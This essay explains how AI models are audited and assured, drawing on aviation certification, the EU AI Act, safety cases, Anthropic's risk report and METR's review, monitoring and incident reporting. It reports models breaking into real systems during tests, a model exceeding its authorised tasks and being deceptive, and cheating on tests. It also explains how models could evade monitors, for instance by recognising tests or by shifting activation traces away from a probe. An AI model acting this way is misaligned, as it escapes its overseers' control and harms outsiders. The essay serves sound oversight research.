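The games may be harder than real audits in one respect. Researchers often train their models to hide the planted fault, while many natural faults are obvious. For example, Opus 4.6 had clearly answered in Russian, so the auditors only needed to find out why.

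Other natural faults turn up where nobody thought to look. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

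The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search provided much better evidence than the first, but only about faults involving internet access, because the filter would have discarded a transcript in which a model did something equally harmful without using the internet.

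## How certification, law and monitoring replace line-by-line inspection

Developers largely decide for themselves which audits to run on a model and when to stop. In fields where faulty software can kill people, regulators decide both in advance. Aviation has some of the strictest of these rules, and they are written for software that an inspector can read.

### How aviation ties requirements to code

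US and European aviation authorities accept a standard called DO-178C for aircraft software. Engineers who follow it write requirements for everything the software must do, then link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An inspector can follow these links from a requirement to see whether anyone implemented it, or from a line of code to see why it is there.

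Structural coverage, the record of which parts of a program the tests have run, catches code that nobody asked for. Suppose someone secretly adds a rule to the loan program that approves anyone called Smith. No requirement mentions the name, so the engineers write no test for it and the approval line doesn't run during testing. The coverage record shows that the line wasn't run, and the engineers have to explain it or remove it.

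DO-178C asks for more coverage where a failure could do more harm:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every line, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every line and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every line |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage |

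Neither tracing code to requirements nor measuring test coverage works as a check on a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret the parameters well enough to link them to requirements, and that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. If a network learned in training to approve everyone called Smith, that rule would not appear as a line of code or as a gap in the coverage record.

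### Learning assurance

In a concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute for line-by-line inspection called learning assurance. An inspector checks how the network was produced and its measured performance, instead of the steps the network follows.

The applicant first defines an operating range, the conditions in which the network will work. For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, this might be a range of aircraft weights and air temperatures. The training and test data must cover that range and meet written standards for completeness and correct labelling. If the applicant divides weight and temperature into 20 bands each, there are 400 combinations, and an inspector can check that each has enough examples. The applicant must also keep records that trace each version of the network to its data and training run.

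Next, the applicant has to put a number on generalisation, which is how well the network does on cases it has not seen. In the simplest method, engineers test the finished network on $n$ new, independent cases. If it gets a share $\hat{e}$ of them wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

If a model errs on 1% of 10,000 test cases, its true error rate is at most about 2.2%. This bound holds only if the test cases resemble real flights, so it is of little use without a well-defined operating range.

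Finally, the applicant must show that the network still performs as well after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. A similar check might have caught the compiler fault in Claude's servers.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B, citing a lack of operating experience and accepted techniques. Excluding levels A and B is also consistent with the limits of testing. For large airliners, regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours and hazardous ones rarer than one in ten million. Butler and Finelli found it impractical to demonstrate failure rates in that range by testing.

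### The unfinished joint standard

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a shared standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

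The standard's first issue will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples, stop learning before use, and would cause a failure ranked no higher than level C. A later issue will cover reinforcement learning. A chatbot would fall outside the standard because of how developers train it, and its operating range would also be hard to define.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has objected that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and show that the deployed system meets them. This is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But measurements, like any test, cover only a sample of possible inputs, so an inspector has good reason to want evidence about the process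 as well.

The FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to certify one small neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D system, and the pilot makes the decision. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare its outputs with the algorithm's.

### What EU law lets authorities see

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies far beyond aviation. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess whether a person should get a loan, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Several bodies can demand access, each under different conditions.

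| Who can ask | What they can see | Condition | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Documents and the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system | They need it for their work | Article 74(12) |
| National market surveillance authorities | Source code of a high-risk system | They give reasons, need the code to check compliance, and have exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient | Article 74(13) |
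| Notified bodies, the outside inspectors that certify some systems before sale | The trained model, including its relevant parameters | They give reasons, need access to check compliance, and have exhausted all other reasonable means | Annex VII, point 4.5 |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | A general-purpose model, through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code | The developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk | Article 92 |

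Source code and parameters are a last resort in this scheme, partly because they are trade secrets. Starting with tests also makes technical sense for a large model, because an authority would learn very little from the inference code about what the model writes. It could learn more from other code. If it suspected a faulty reward, for example, it would learn a lot from the program that graded the model's answers in training.

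The EU AI Act gives only a narrow explicit right to see a model's parameters. Among stand-alone high-risk uses, outside certification under Article 43 applies mainly to biometric systems, while a company that sells a loan-scoring network assesses its own compliance. An authority that later investigates that network can request its source code under Article 74, but the article does not mention parameters.

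Much of this is not yet usable because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An authority can demand source code only to check compliance with those duties, so it cannot use that power until they apply.

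The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, and under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### What the code of practice requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

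The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55. Signatories agree to use methods such as red-teaming, task-based tests and experiments on whether a model helps people do something dangerous. They must also run open-ended tests for behaviour that nobody predicted.

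The code addresses several weaknesses of testing. Evaluators must have enough time, computing power and access to bring out a model's full abilities, and they must try to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

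These rules make it harder for a developer to run a few easy tests and declare success. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test, and the rules can't supply one.

### A safety case

Before releasing a model, signatories of the code must also explain to the AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Engineers call this kind of document a safety case. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

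Suppose a company claims that its AI agent can't pay out more than $100 without a person's approval. Its evidence is the code that blocks larger payments, along with test results for that code. The company argues that every payment passes through this code. If the agent has a second route to the bank, the claim is false even though the code and the test results are sound.

Plausible evidence can easily hide this kind of gap. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using readings from inside another small model as evidence. When Yoo secretly swapped in readings from a different passage, the auditing model cited almost as much evidence, with 9.65 pieces per report compared with 10.13 for the right readings. In 39 of the 60 reports, it described the policy mostly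 correctly but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report structured like a safety case. The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. One of its main claims was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July.

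The argument splits misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic already knows about, an unknown kind that appears across many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular contexts, like the bad answers about fishing trips. For each kind $k$, the expected harm is a product of three numbers:

$$R = \sum_k P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that the misalignment exists, $H_k$ is the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If the probability is 10% and safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, the expected harm is 2% of $H_k$. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is very useful, because nobody knows how to measure its quantities.

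Anthropic's case that $P$ is low depends heavily on not having seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence only if the company would have noticed it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and monitoring would detect this 90% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model can hide well enough that monitoring would detect the misalignment only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

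Anthropic begins by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. Its report lists the possibility that this is wrong as a limitation. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that Anthropic did not notice that test runs had unintended internet access until incidents at OpenAI prompted it to look. Thezvi also objects to the claim that the report's eight routes to catastrophe are sufficient. A company's success against eight dangers it prepared for is little evidence that it could handle one it did not prepare for.

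### What METR concluded

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

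The reviewers were fairly comfortable with the formula's total because $H$ was small, though they doubted the evidence on $P$ and $U$. Their reassurance therefore won't last indefinitely, since $H$ grows as models become more capable. The tests that would detect this growth are also becoming less useful. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

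In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 has no such record because only Anthropic uses it.

The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored it but made no redactions. In early November, METR published a deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but concludes that the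 models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check much of the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the more basic problem is that AI companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. METR's reviewers had to judge an argument that Anthropic had designed, because they had no published standard like those an aviation inspector uses to check an aircraft.

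### Tests as a condition of release

A safety case matters most if a bad one can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

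The decision shows that tests can stop a commercially important product even when nobody can point to a faulty line of code. But OpenAI made the decision itself, using its own tests and standards, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't get a design certified by lowering the standard it has to meet.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. When a developer fails a test, changes the model and tries again, a pass becomes weaker evidence. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests 20 unsafe versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is

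$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Training can also teach a model to do well on the test without fixing the fault, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened. New tests from outsiders can help show whether it has. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's private scenarios, which is some evidence that it improved on more than OpenAI's own tests. However, Gray Swan's scenarios measure cheating, not deception in general.

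By the time a model is tested for release, employees may already be using it to write code or run experiments, as Anthropic's staff do with Model 2. A decision not to release it therefore protects the public from only some of the dangers.

The tests themselves can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to models for general release. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

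### Staged release

Developers can release a model to a small group first, which limits the damage from any fault their tests missed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. The FAA recommends a similar approach for AI in aviation, starting with less critical functions and lower-risk settings such as drones and experimental aircraft.

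Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, and the first group of users makes 100,000 requests a day. That group would see about three failures a month, while a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily. Staged release gives the developer a chance to find the fault after it has affected about three people instead of thousands.

Staged release works poorly for faults that depend on who is using the model. Trusted early customers may never try to misuse it, and a small group may never type a hidden trigger. Developers also can't withdraw a model from earlier users once they have published its parameters.

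### Monitoring in use

After release, developers watch for failures as the model handles real requests. A blocking monitor checks an output or action before it takes effect and can stop it. An asynchronous monitor reads the record afterwards. Anthropic uses both kinds to monitor its own staff's use of its models.

A blocking monitor can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. Asynchronous monitoring reviews actions afterwards, so it can use slower, more careful methods. It suits harm that builds up over many steps or that can be undone, such as a bad change to a program that nobody has installed yet. It is too late to help if an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends out a password.

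People also have limited time to review what monitors flag. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the monitoring covers only part of the company's internal use and that people review about 50 cases a week. If a monitor flagged one in 10,000 of ten million transcripts, 50 reviews would cover 5% of the 1,000 flagged cases. Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the trained filters that look for dangerous content.

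### What activation-based monitors add

Most monitors read what a model writes, so they can miss a plan that it never puts into words. An activation-based monitor reads the numbers inside the network as the model works. In its simplest form, researchers find a direction $v$ in the activations that is associated with, say, deception, and the program raises an alarm when

$$v \cdot h > t$$

where $h$ is the current activation and $t$ is a threshold. The network has already calculated $h$, so this check costs very little. It can also run before the model has finished its answer, which allows a developer to stop an action in time.

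Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For example, the natural language autoencoder sometimes produces false statements, and it takes too much computation to use on every token.

An activation monitor is useful as a second line of defence if it catches what a text monitor misses. Suppose the text monitor misses 20% of bad actions and the activation monitor misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss only 6%. If the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, the combination still misses 20%. Developers can't assume the lower figure without testing the two together on real failures, and they have few confirmed examples.

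Training a model to avoid setting off the monitor would make the monitor less reliable. Gradient descent could lower the number of alarms either by removing the bad behaviour or by moving its traces away from the direction $v$, and the alarm count alone wouldn't show which had happened.

### Incident reporting

If every earlier measure fails, reporting the incident can still help others avoid the same fault. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as theft of the model's parameters, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

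These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a fault that nobody notices triggers no deadline. Anthropic, for example, did not discover a January 2026 break-in until August. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so reporting the first one earlier might have prevented the others.

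The AI Security Institute published its own report on the Mythos 5 runs on 4 August, and has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests.
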